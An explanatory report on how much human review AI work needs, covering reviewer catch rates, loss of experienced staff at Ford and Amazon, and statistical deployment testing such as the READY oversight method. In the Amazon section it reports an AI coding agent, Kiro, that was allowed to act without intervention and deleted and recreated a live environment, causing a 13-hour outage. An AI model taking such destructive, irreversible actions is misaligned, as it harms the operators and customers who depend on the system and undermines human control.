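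The insurer in the earlier helpline example had three reviewers for 200,000 answers a year. If each spends 1,500 hours a year checking and needs five minutes per answer, together they can check 54,000 answers, or 27 percent. Even if they caught every error in those answers, 73 percent of all errors would reach customers. Checking every answer would take about 11 reviewers and cost an extra $400,000 a year, most of the $570,000 the insurer expected to save.

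How much human review an AI system needs depends on its accuracy and on whether the firm can tell which cases to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an example of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To bring both up to 76 percent accuracy, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's cases and 29.6 percent of the other's.

Plans can also rely on optimistic estimates of how many errors reviewers will catch. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to find mistakes in US food aid payments. It assumes that staff correct 80 percent of the real errors the AI flags, and it also tests 60 and 100 percent. Even 60 percent is about twice the rate that Biro's doctors achieved. Correcting a flagged error should be easier than finding one in a fluent draft, so the assumption may be fair for this task. A firm that used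 the same rate to plan for unflagged errors would probably have too few reviewers.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats the gap between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result as the main limit on what firms can safely automate. In its model, the cost of automation falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verification depends on human time. Automation is safe where both costs are low. It is dangerous where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and a firm may still gain by automating such work because much of the harm falls on others. The model is theoretical, and better checking tools could lower the cost of verification faster than it assumes.

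The cost of checking AI output also explains why a firm may prefer to leave some decisions with people. Suppose an employee who costs $33 an hour takes 20 minutes to decide a claim, at a cost of $11. An AI does it for $1, but a reviewer has to spend 15 minutes reading the same file, which costs another $8.25. The firm saves $1.75 per claim. If review lets through just one additional $200 error in every 100 claims, that costs $2 per claim, more than the firm saves. Where a person can check the result in seconds, as with an image or a few lines of code, using the AI is cheaper. Catalini and colleagues note that people could quickly check the output of the first widely used AI products.

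### Remedies

Planting errors among real cases keeps reviewers alert and lets firms measure how many they catch. Epping and colleagues tested a similar method on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. In every group, 20 percent of the images to be labeled showed cancerous cells. These were mixed with images that had known answers, and people received feedback on those. Cancerous cells appeared in 20 percent of the feedback images in some groups and 50 percent in others. People who saw more cancerous cells in the feedback images missed fewer in the real ones. Asking people how likely a cell was to be cancerous, instead of asking for a yes or no, also reduced misses. The participants were labeling images, not reviewing AI decisions, so firms should test the method on their own reviewers.

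A firm can estimate a reviewer's catch rate by planting errors in the AI's work. If the reviewer finds 40 of 100, the estimate is 40 percent, give or take about 10 points. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, because a misspelled name doesn't test whether the reviewer would notice that the AI had applied the wrong exclusion. The firm also has to remove any planted errors the reviewer missed before they reach a customer.

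Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces overreliance, according to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But the reviewer then does the whole job, so the firm saves little or nothing on that case. A firm could do this for a random sample of cases to measure how much the AI's answers influence its reviewers. Explanations of the AI's answer cost the firm less but can increase overreliance. They help when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem.

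Reviewers need fewer cases when their quota leaves no time for a proper check, but more time doesn't guarantee more care. Dell'Acqua hired recruiters for an hour, enough for about 80 seconds per application, but those given an AI that was 85 percent accurate spent only 19 seconds on each. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often, although it may have made the resulting errors more serious. The researchers saw few such errors, so they could have missed an effect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue and giving them ways to keep up their own skills.

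A firm might also add reviewers and go by the majority, but this fails when most of them miss the error. If three reviewers each independently catch 30 percent of errors, at least two will catch the same error only about 22 percent of the time. Epping and colleagues found the same pattern in the student experiment, where groups missed more of the rare cancerous cells than individuals did. Acting on any single objection would raise the catch rate to about 66 percent, but also cause more false alarms. The real gain would be smaller, because reviewers tend to overlook the same things.

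A second AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but it misses some kinds of errors. The model that caught every planted wrong figure with nine lookups had specific figures to check. AI judges are much worse at noticing omissions from medical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested five kinds of fix, and none made the judges good enough to use. The doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they missed most of both.

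Tracking override rates can make reviewers' decisions worse, even though it seems like an easy way to find those who approve everything. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers in July 2025 to categorize images. They gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would get better-paid work afterwards. Some freelancers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, and others knew the evaluator would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer.

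The freelancers whose switching was visible to evaluators adopted the AI's answer in 26.2 percent of cases, compared with 30.5 percent for the others, and their accuracy was 76.4 percent, compared with 79.1 percent. Almog had told them that evaluators would judge only how accurate they were likely to be, but their worry about being judged for switching was partly justified. When he later had freelancers rate one another, they penalized three additional switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer.

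Reviewers who know that their manager tracks how often they override the AI may reject good advice to look independent, and a target for agreement can make them accept bad advice. The override rate is more useful as a warning about the whole process. If it falls from 8 to 2 percent in a month, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Testing the reviewers with planted errors can show which.

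## What organizations lose when experienced staff leave

People usually learn to spot an AI's mistakes by doing the work themselves for years. They also learn things about the company's products, customers and systems that nobody has written down. When they leave, AI and newer staff can often handle the routine cases, so managers may notice little until something unusual goes wrong.

### What experienced staff do besides routine work

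The most experienced people in a claims department may do several things that never show up in its workload figures:

- They know facts that the company has not recorded, such as that one repair firm always bills two jobs on the same invoice.
- They take the cases that fit no rule, such as a house that a landslide damaged during a flood.
- They notice when a system starts to behave differently. Someone who has refused about five storm claims a week for years will ask questions when the number reaches 12.
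- They train the people who will replace them.

A company can record part of this knowledge, and language models help because they can search years of emails and documents. But people write down only what they think to mention, and the records go out of date.

Suppose a company employs four senior engineers at $150,000 a year each, and a serious, unusual failure happens at random about once every two years, costing $100,000 in lost sales per hour. The company can fix such a failure in 2 hours with these engineers or 20 hours without them. Dismissing the four saves $600,000 a year, but the 18 extra hours cost $1.8 million per failure, or an average of $900,000 a year.

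The chance that no such failure happens in the first t years is

e^(−t/2)

The chance of no such failure is 61 percent over one year, 37 percent over two and 22 percent over three. The company will therefore probably end its first year with $600,000 more and no sign of a problem, and other companies may copy it. A single failure would then cancel three years of savings. If such failures came only once every four years, the extra cost would average $450,000 a year, less than the $600,000 saved. A manager needs to know how often these failures happen and how long they would take to fix without the senior staff, and can't learn either from one good year.

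### The argument that AI hides the loss

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how a company could weaken itself without anyone acting in bad faith. AI produces work that looks right, and managers conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work. They hire fewer people and depend more on outside AI providers. The remaining staff spend more time checking the AI's work, unwritten knowledge disappears, and fewer juniors learn the job. When many firms do the same, whole industries run short of experienced people.

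Rohde calls the managers' mistake "capability masking" and the later decline "capability erosion". He compares the result to debt because the company maintains its output now by using up skills it will have to rebuild later. Managers can count this quarter's savings, but they can't easily trace a shortage of experienced engineers in five years to one hiring freeze.

The paper is mostly conceptual. Rohde draws on existing research, collects no new data, and does not measure how many companies have lost skills this way. Most of his evidence comes from software, and much of it concerns tools from 2023 to 2025. His most striking example is a 2025 METR trial in which experienced developers worked on large software projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The developers said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of their projects.

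AI has become much better at writing software since then, so the 19 percent figure is a poor guide to today's tools. Rohde himself cites research in which well-run software teams produced more with AI. He argues that these gains come from AI assisting teams that still review the work, and that they don't justify removing the reviewers. He doesn't compare how long companies take to recover from unusual failures before and after experienced staff leave, which would test his theory directly. Ford and Amazon are the closest real examples, but neither is a clean test.

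### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026, Ford executives said that the carmaker had relied increasingly on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had "mistakenly" thought that AI would produce a high-quality vehicle if the company simply gave it the design requirements, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality* (Moore, 2026) reports that many of Ford's most experienced engineers had retired or left before the company built their knowledge into its AI systems.

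Over three years Ford hired 350 veteran engineers, whom it calls "gray beards". Some were former employees and others came from suppliers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). Ford's press release, which KBEW 98 Country reposted, gives the number as roughly 300, perhaps because it covers only vehicle engineering. These engineers have no daily production duties. They run mandatory weekly reviews to look for possible failures in a design before it reaches the factory. They also train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools.

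Ford still uses AI. One of its systems uses smartphones on the assembly line to check things like hose and electrical connections, and alerts the operator when something looks wrong. Rogelberg reports that it runs in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras. The system assists operators, who make the corrections themselves. The executives described the tools that had disappointed them only in general terms and gave no error rates.

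Ford's executives say that engineers retired or left and that the company paid too little attention to what they knew. Motor1 writes that some of the staff who returned had lost their jobs to AI, and people often cite Ford as a company that replaced engineers with AI and then had to rehire them. The executives did not describe it that way, so Ford is better evidence for the value of experienced people than for the failure of AI layoffs.

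Ford rose from 15th among mainstream brands in 2023 to 10th in 2025 and first in 2026 in the research firm J.D. Power's Initial Quality Study, which counts the problems that owners report in the first 90 days. J.D. Power reports that Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles and second-placed Nissan had 156. Ford's score was 41 lower than before, according to *What Is the J.D. Power Initial Quality Study?*, a page by the Ford dealer Nucar Ford Lebanon. The industry average fell from 192 to 175, so Ford improved by about 24 problems more than the average brand. Ford reports that its warranty costs fell by $500 million in 2025.

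The veteran engineers were only one of several changes at Ford, and any of these could have contributed:

- Ford replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing.
- It now takes finished engines apart every day to look for faults, instead of about once every three months, and a predictive system helps choose which ones, according to Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day*.
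- It made its durability tests tougher, and some now simulate up to 15 years of use, Automotive Addicts reports.
- The cameras on the assembly line may have caught more faults.

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, credited "old-fashioned hard work" above all. Nobody outside the company can separate these causes, because Ford made the changes over the same few years.

The survey is also a weak measure of safety, since it counts a confusing touchscreen as a problem but not a part that fails after five years. Recalls are a closer measure, and Ford's record on them is much worse. Ford had issued 153 by 23 December 2025, about twice General Motors' previous record of 77, according to Supercar Blondie's *Ford's recalls actually helped the brand climb to its highest reliability score*. Ford (2025) attributed the increase to a strategy of finding and fixing faults quickly, and said it had more than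 doubled its team of safety and technical experts.

More than 75 percent of customers affected by recalls own older models, according to UAW-Ford (2026), a message from the company's joint program with the United Auto Workers union. If so, Ford designed most of the recalled vehicles before the new reviews could have had much effect. Recalls of the vehicles it designs now will be a better test of the veterans' work, but that record will take years to build up.

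### Amazon's layoffs, AI tools and outages

Ford publicly described its own mistake. Amazon disputes most of what the press has reported about its outages, which is based largely on internal documents that journalists saw.

Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told staff in June 2025 that he expected efficiency gains from AI to shrink the corporate workforce (Fortune, 2025). The company laid off about 14,000 people that October and cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026. The October layoff hit engineers as well as middle managers. Engineers made up nearly 40 percent of the more than 4,700 cuts listed in filings with several US states, according to *Engineers aren’t safe anymore* (Business Today, 2025). Amazon first linked the October cuts to the rise of AI, but Jassy later described them as a matter of culture.

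Amazon also wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to Telecom Live's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*, which cites the Financial Times. In a November memo, the company steered them toward Kiro, its own coding agent, and said it did not plan to support more third-party tools, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025).

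#### The December outage

In mid-December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that lets customers track their cloud spending went down for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the tool ran. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

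Amazon replied that a user had caused the outage by setting access permissions wrongly, which could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS.

Both accounts may be right, since Amazon explains why the agent was able to delete the environment and the newspaper's sources explain why it did. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) sides with Amazon on responsibility, arguing that an engineer who lets an agent run without limits is to blame for the result, but adds that companies such as Amazon encourage overuse. An engineer who knew the service might not have deleted it to fix a problem, even with the same faulty permissions. Amazon's remedy included mandatory review by a second person before anyone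 gets access to live systems, which takes up the time of people who know those systems.

#### The March outages

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. On 2 March it showed wrong delivery times at checkout, and on 5 March many shoppers could not pay, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Internal documents put the lost orders at 120,000 for the 2 March incident and 6.3 million for the 5 March one, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

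Amazon senior vice president Dave Treadwell asked engineers to attend a weekly meeting that was normally optional. A briefing note listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that someone deleted that reference before the meeting. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for any change they made with AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

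Amazon called much of this false. It said it had introduced no new approval rule for engineers working with AI. It also said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company reportedly did begin a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, with stricter reviews and more documentation, but the reported measures covered critical changes in general.

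Amazon's denial and the internal note may also describe different periods, since the denial concerns outages within about a week and the note covered several months. One AI-related incident in a week could belong to a longer pattern, but neither side has published a list of incidents, so outsiders can't tell how large a part AI played.

The outdated wiki best fits Rohde's argument. The AI had access to the written record, but the record was wrong, and a colleague who had worked on the system for years might have known that. But nobody has shown that the person who looked after that page had left Amazon, or that the layoffs contributed to any of the outages. Fully staffed companies have outages too. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that the large AWS failure of October 2025 came from a fault in the system that directs internet traffic to the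 right address, not from AI coding tools.

The pressure on the remaining staff is easier to see. One longtime employee told the Financial Times that the workload was growing and problems were piling up. A sign-off rule like the reported one would add to that workload. Suppose 40 junior engineers each submit five changes a week, and ten senior engineers divide the reviews, which take half an hour each. Each senior engineer then spends ten hours a week on reviews. If AI raises the number of changes to eight per junior engineer, and two of the senior engineers leave, the other eight must each spend 20 hours a week on reviews.

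Amazon could settle much of the dispute by publishing the share of changes that cause incidents, with and without AI, for work of similar difficulty. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell from the outages whether Amazon's AI tools make its website less reliable than its engineers did on their own. Holger Mueller of the research firm Constellation said in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* that AI code should be judged against the human error rate.

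### Training successors

Companies also lose experience when they stop hiring beginners, but this takes longer to show. Suppose a company has 20 senior engineers, two of whom retire each year, and hires two juniors a year who need five years to become senior. It then stops hiring juniors for three years because AI can do their work. The number of senior engineers stays at 20 for five years, since the juniors hired earlier are still becoming senior. Over the next three years, six more seniors retire with nobody ready to replace them, which leaves 14. If managers notice in the sixth year and hire extra juniors, the first of them will become senior in the eleventh.

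Rohde compares this with US government agencies that still depend on decades-old software and struggle to find people who understand it. The problem could be smaller if AI learns to do the senior engineers' work before the shortage arrives, or if it helps juniors learn faster, as it seems to have done for the newest support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. A company that stops hiring is relying on one of these things happening.

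IBM reported that AskHR, an AI assistant for its own employees, resolved about 94 percent of common human resources requests. Chief executive Arvind Krishna said in 2025 that AI had replaced a few hundred human resources workers, but that total employment had grown because IBM was hiring programmers and salespeople. In February 2026 IBM announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year. Its human resources chief argued that companies that stop recruiting beginners will run short of mid-level managers later. IBM sells AI to businesses, so it benefits from claims that AI saves money and creates jobs. The new hires are also not the people whose work AskHR took over, so the case doesn't show that IBM regretted automating that work.

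### How many companies regret their cuts

If losing experienced people is costly, some companies should want them back. Surveys and forecasts appear to show that many do, but most come from firms that sell something related to hiring or layoffs.

The most quoted figure on employers' regret over AI redundancies comes from a 2025 poll by Orgvue, which makes workforce-planning software. Of more than 1,000 senior managers in several countries, 39 percent said their organization had made people redundant because of AI, and 55 percent of those admitted to wrong decisions about the redundancies. That is about 21 percent of everyone polled, not a majority of employers. Managers could also give that answer if they had cut the right number of jobs but dismissed the wrong people. The poll doesn't show whether the AI failed, and it was published before the models of 2026.

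Careerminds and Robert Half have each polled people who manage staffing about jobs that their companies cut because of AI and later refilled. Both pollsters have a commercial interest in the subject, since Careerminds sells help with layoffs and Robert Half, a recruitment agency, earns fees when companies hire. The answers also depend on respondents' memories and on what they count as the same job. If a company cut 50 support agents and hired 10 people to supervise the AI, a manager there might report that it had rehired, or that it had not.

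SHL's October 2026 survey covered workers instead of managers, which makes it more useful for estimating what it would take to bring people back. But all 2,036 respondents had jobs, so the survey left out dismissed workers who were still looking for one and might have accepted worse terms. Only some respondents had lost a job to AI and then received an offer to return. If 5 percent had, the finding that 51 percent wanted a substantial raise would be based on about 100 people and could be off by ten points either way.

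Forrester's forecast that employers will reverse half of their AI layoffs, and Gartner's similar one for customer service, are even weaker evidence. Both firms sell advice on such decisions. The forecasts are also hard to prove wrong, because rehiring done quietly or under a new job title is hard to detect, and almost any later hire could count as a reversal.

Companies also rehire people whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI. Visier, which sells software for analyzing staff data, examined the records of about 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that around 5.3 percent of laid-off workers returned to their former employer. The figure comes from payroll records rather than opinions, but it covers only Visier's customers and leaves out jobs that someone else filled.

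Even this low rate can make regret look common in a poll. If each dismissed worker has a 5.3 percent chance of returning, the chance that a company rehires at least one of n people is

1 − (1 − 0.053)ⁿ

The chance that a company takes back at least one person it dismissed is about 66 percent if it dismissed 20 people and over 99 percent if it dismissed 100. These figures assume that each return is independent, which is not quite true. Still, a poll that asked companies whether they had taken back anyone they dismissed because of AI could find that most had, even if AI layoffs were no more likely to fail than any others.

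A better study would count the posts a company cut because of AI and how many of those posts it refilled within two years, then compare the share refilled with that at similar companies that cut posts for other reasons. A low share would still not prove that the AI was doing the work well, because some companies can't get their former staff back and others accept slower repairs or worse service.

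## What evidence should be required before AI takes over work

A company that tests an AI while its experienced staff are still there can use them in two ways. They can work out the right answers to difficult cases, and their own results on the same cases show how reliably people do the work now. Both are much harder to get once they have left. The deployment gate for giving work to AI should therefore be a test that the company finishes before it dismisses anyone. The test has six steps:

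1. Define the job and what counts as doing it correctly.
2. Collect real cases, including hard and rare ones.
3. Measure the human baseline, which is how often staff get the same cases wrong.
4. Set the reliability the AI must reach, and a separate limit on severe errors.
5. Choose the oversight policy, the rule that decides which cases a person reviews.
6. Confirm the result on cases that played no part in the earlier choices.

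The company should write down its definitions and limits before it sees any results. Otherwise it may pick, perhaps unintentionally, the ones the AI happens to meet.

### Defining the job

An insurer that wants an AI to decide storm damage claims might count a decision as correct if the AI rightly accepts or refuses the claim, sets the payment within $100 of the right amount, and gives the claimant the true reason. The insurer should also decide when referring a claim to a person counts as correct. For example, the AI would be right to refer a claim with missing photographs, but not to refer every second claim.

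The definition may also need to cover how the AI reached its answer, because a method that works by luck on one case can fail on the next. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about real hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. Besides yes and no, a system could answer that the record lacked the necessary data or that the evidence was medically ambiguous. Clinicians listed shortcuts the systems must not take, such as treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it happened.

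The systems answered between 65.3 and 76.1 percent of the questions correctly. When the researchers counted only correct answers reached without a forbidden shortcut, the scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking changed. Another AI model judged whether a system had taken a shortcut, so the lower scores include that model's mistakes.

A strict definition can also reject good work. If the insurer's AI pays the right amount but skips a check that makes no difference to storm claims, the customer loses nothing. The insurer should require only steps that could lead to a wrong decision on another claim if skipped.

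### Choosing cases and measuring the staff

A random sample of recent cases shows how the AI would do on ordinary work, but it may contain very few hard cases. The insurer can add hard cases to the test, then weight the results to match its real mix of claims. Suppose the cause of damage is disputed in 5 percent of claims, and the AI gets 20 percent of those wrong and 2 percent of the rest. Its error rate on the real mix is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9 percent. If disputed claims made up half the test and the insurer didn't weight the results, the measured error rate would be 11 percent.

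Chatrath and colleagues balanced cases with clear and unclear answers in their benchmark. They warn that the mix does not show how common each kind is in practice, so a hospital can't infer its own error rate from the scores.

Many published tests leave out the human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for AI models that answer questions about images and found that 52 reported no human result. Only one stated how long its human participants had for each question. A company therefore usually has to measure its own staff. It can mix the test cases into their ordinary work, so that they take their usual time and care, and then ask experienced colleagues to decide which answers are right without knowing which came from the AI.

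Those colleagues will sometimes disagree. Two clinicians who separately judged the same 25 cases from the hospital benchmark, using evidence that AI models had already collected, agreed on 80 percent. If each case has one right answer, at least one clinician was wrong in every disagreement, so their average error rate was at least 10 percent. A company that assumed its staff were always right would hold the AI to a standard that people don't meet.

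Testing staff and the AI on the same cases also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose an insurer's staff get 40 of 1,000 claims wrong and the AI gets 30 wrong, including 10 that the staff also got wrong. That leaves 30 claims that only the staff got wrong and 20 that only the AI got wrong. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five, so the insurer can't yet conclude that the AI is better.

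### How strict the standard should be

The staff's own error rate is a natural starting point, because customers already live with it. For errors that are cheap to fix, a company can reasonably accept more of them if the AI saves enough money:

extra error rate it can accept = saving per case / cost of one error

In the earlier insurance helpline example, the AI saved $2.85 per question before counting severe errors. It could therefore make $20 errors 14 percentage points more often than staff and still break even. For $20,000 errors, the formula gives the earlier limit of about one extra error per 7,000 questions.

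The formula treats a dollar the company saves as equal to a dollar a customer loses. That is hard to defend for severe errors, because the customers who lose $20,000 get little of the saving. A fairer limit is that the AI must make severe errors no more often than the staff do.

One reason to be stricter still is that a software flaw, like the one at Meta, keeps causing harm until someone fixes it. The required reliability should also rise as people check less of the work, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend. They suggest that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves a restricted trial. In aviation, where one failure can kill hundreds of people, the US regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers can't fly for billions of hours to confirm that rate, so they also rely on backup systems and on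 analysis of how each part might fail.

A target for accuracy alone can favor the more dangerous AI, so severe errors need a separate limit. Suppose two AIs each process 10,000 claims. The first makes 100 errors of $200 each, and the second makes 10 errors of $2,000 each. The total loss is $20,000 either way, but the second is 99.9 percent accurate and the first only 99 percent. A family might cope with losing $200 but be unable to pay its rent after losing $2,000.

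### How many cases the test needs

Severe errors are rare, so a small test will probably contain none. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. A test of n cases without a single error therefore supports, at 95 percent confidence, an error rate below about

3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

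| Cases tested without an error | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 0.005%, or one in 20,000 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests of whether AI models produce harmful output. By its calculation, showing with 95 percent confidence that a model does so in less than 0.1 percent of cases takes more than 2,995 cases without a failure, or 4,603 for 99 percent confidence. The largest test it reviews has 2,100 cases. A model that produces harmful output in 0.1 percent of cases would pass a test of 313 prompts without a failure 73 percent of the time.

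Engineers have long tested mechanical and electrical parts this way. The rule assumes that nobody adjusted the product to pass the particular test, but *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the case in which developers did. A company should therefore keep its test cases away from the vendor.

A test that allows no errors also fails many good systems. If the limit on the error rate is 0.1 percent and an AI's true error rate is half that, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends choosing the number of cases to limit the chances of both passing a bad system and failing a good one. In this example, a test of about 19,400 cases that allows up to 12 errors would pass the good AI about 80 percent of the time and an AI at the limit 5 percent of the time.

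A purely random test can be impractical when severe errors are rare. The helpline's staff made one severe error in 20,000 questions. Showing that the AI does no worse would take 60,000 questions without a severe error, almost a third of the year's calls. An AI exactly as good as the staff would have only a 5 percent chance of passing that test.

The insurer can do much better if it knows which questions lead to severe errors. Suppose they occur only when customers ask whether a policy covers expensive damage, and that these are 5 percent of questions, or 10,000 a year. The AI's 50 severe errors a year are then one in every 200 of these questions. A test of 600 of them would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the problem. The insurer could also have staff answer all 10,000. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,700 hours a year, the work of a little more than one full-time employee, and it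 would avoid the $800,000 cost of the extra severe errors. This works only if the software can recognize such questions and severe errors don't happen elsewhere.

The insurer may also be wrong about which failures are possible. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. The chance that the next case will reveal a new kind can be estimated simply by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases tested. If 1,000 cases have turned up five kinds of failure that each appeared once, the chance is about 0.5 percent. The paper's method calculates a cautious upper limit on this chance as results come in, and testing stops when the limit falls below a level chosen in advance. The method doesn't measure how bad the undiscovered failures would be.

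### Choosing the oversight policy

An AI that isn't reliable enough alone may be reliable enough if people review some of its work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), for deciding how much to review.

Let π be an oversight policy. R(π) is its reliability, the share of cases that the AI and the reviewers together get right. C(π) is its average cost per case, including the AI and the reviewers' time. If Y is the required reliability, the company should choose the policy that

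has the lowest C(π) among those with R(π) ≥ Y

If no policy reaches Y, the AI isn't ready for the job at that standard, whatever it costs. The company can add a limit on severe harm, such as a maximum average loss in the worst 0.1 percent of cases. In the example with 10,000 claims, the average loss in those cases is $200 for the AI with small errors and $2,000 for the one with large errors.

The study tested one simple kind of policy, in which the AI states how confident it is and a person reviews every answer below a chosen threshold. Let c be the share of cases accepted without review, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Then

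R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

C = cost of the AI + (1 − c) × cost of a review

A higher threshold sends more cases to people, which costs more and usually makes the result more reliable.

Chatrath and colleagues applied READY to the 750 hospital cases and the 16 systems. They used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to check the result. A system qualified only if the lower end of its estimated range, at 95 percent confidence, reached the target of 76 percent. Five of the systems show the main patterns:

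| System | Right without review | Cases sent to people | Reliability with review | Lower end of the range | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with people reviewing everything |

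GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, the two systems mentioned earlier, differed in accuracy by 0.3 points, or one case out of 375. Yet GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was less useful for identifying its mistakes. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. At the earlier example's prices of $1 for the AI and $8.25 for a review, a claim would cost an insurer $3.44 with Claude Sonnet 5 and $4.23 with GPT-5.4.

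The exact shares of cases that people must review depend partly on chance. Some systems state only a few levels of confidence, so a small rise in the threshold can send many more cases to people. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate without human review, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were right. Yet people had to review 61.9 percent of Qwen's cases and 33.9 percent of MiniMax's. Chatrath and colleagues therefore advise comparing systems across a range of targets.

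### What the READY study assumed about reviewers

The researchers had no one review the cases that the policies sent to people, and instead assumed that 90 percent of them would end up right. The paper's figures imply that Claude Sonnet 5 was already right in about 55 percent of those cases. To reach 90 percent, reviewers would have to catch about 78 percent of its errors in them and change none of its right answers. The doctors in Biro's experiment caught 25 to 35 percent.

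Claude Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers caught only about 28 percent of those errors, while GPT-5.4 would need reviewers who caught about 56 percent. The two systems differ in cost, and with realistic reviewers the company might be able to use only Claude Sonnet 5.

Chatrath and colleagues also repeated the analysis with weaker reviewers, choosing new thresholds each time. When they assumed that 80 percent of reviewed cases would end up right, the share of cases sent to people, averaged over all systems and a range of targets, rose from 53 to 76 percent. In most combinations of system and target, people had to review every case. A company that wants to use READY should first measure how accurate its reviewers are, for example by planting errors in the cases they check.

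The 76 percent target is low. An insurer that met it exactly would get almost one claim in four wrong, and three of the systems came within half a percentage point of it without human review. At a target of 85 percent, every system needed people to review more than 90 percent of cases. Human accuracy on these questions is unknown, but it may be well below 100 percent, since two clinicians agreed only four times out of five. Even so, few companies would accept 76 percent for work that affects people's money or health.

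The answers counted as correct came mostly from three AI models, and all three agreed on 556 of the 750 cases. Clinicians checked a sample and agreed with 64 of 70 verdicts. Two of those models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the systems tested, and a system that makes the same mistakes as the judges is marked correct. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation and benefits if companies decide they need more of it. These points make the individual percentages less reliable, but they don't affect the reasoning behind the method, which a company can apply to its own cases with its own reviewers.

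### Confirming the result on new cases

A company that tries many thresholds and keeps the best one will usually pick one that did well partly by luck. When Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that just met the target on the first half of the cases, only 46 percent of the resulting policies qualified on the second half. When they aimed five points above the target, 95 percent qualified.

GLM-5.2 failed even with this margin. Its estimated reliability of 76.2 percent was above the target, but the uncertainty range extended down to 72.5 percent because people reviewed so few cases that the result depended almost entirely on the AI. The company must not adjust the threshold until GLM-5.2 passes on the same cases, because they would then be used to choose the threshold rather than to check it. It must test any new threshold on new cases.

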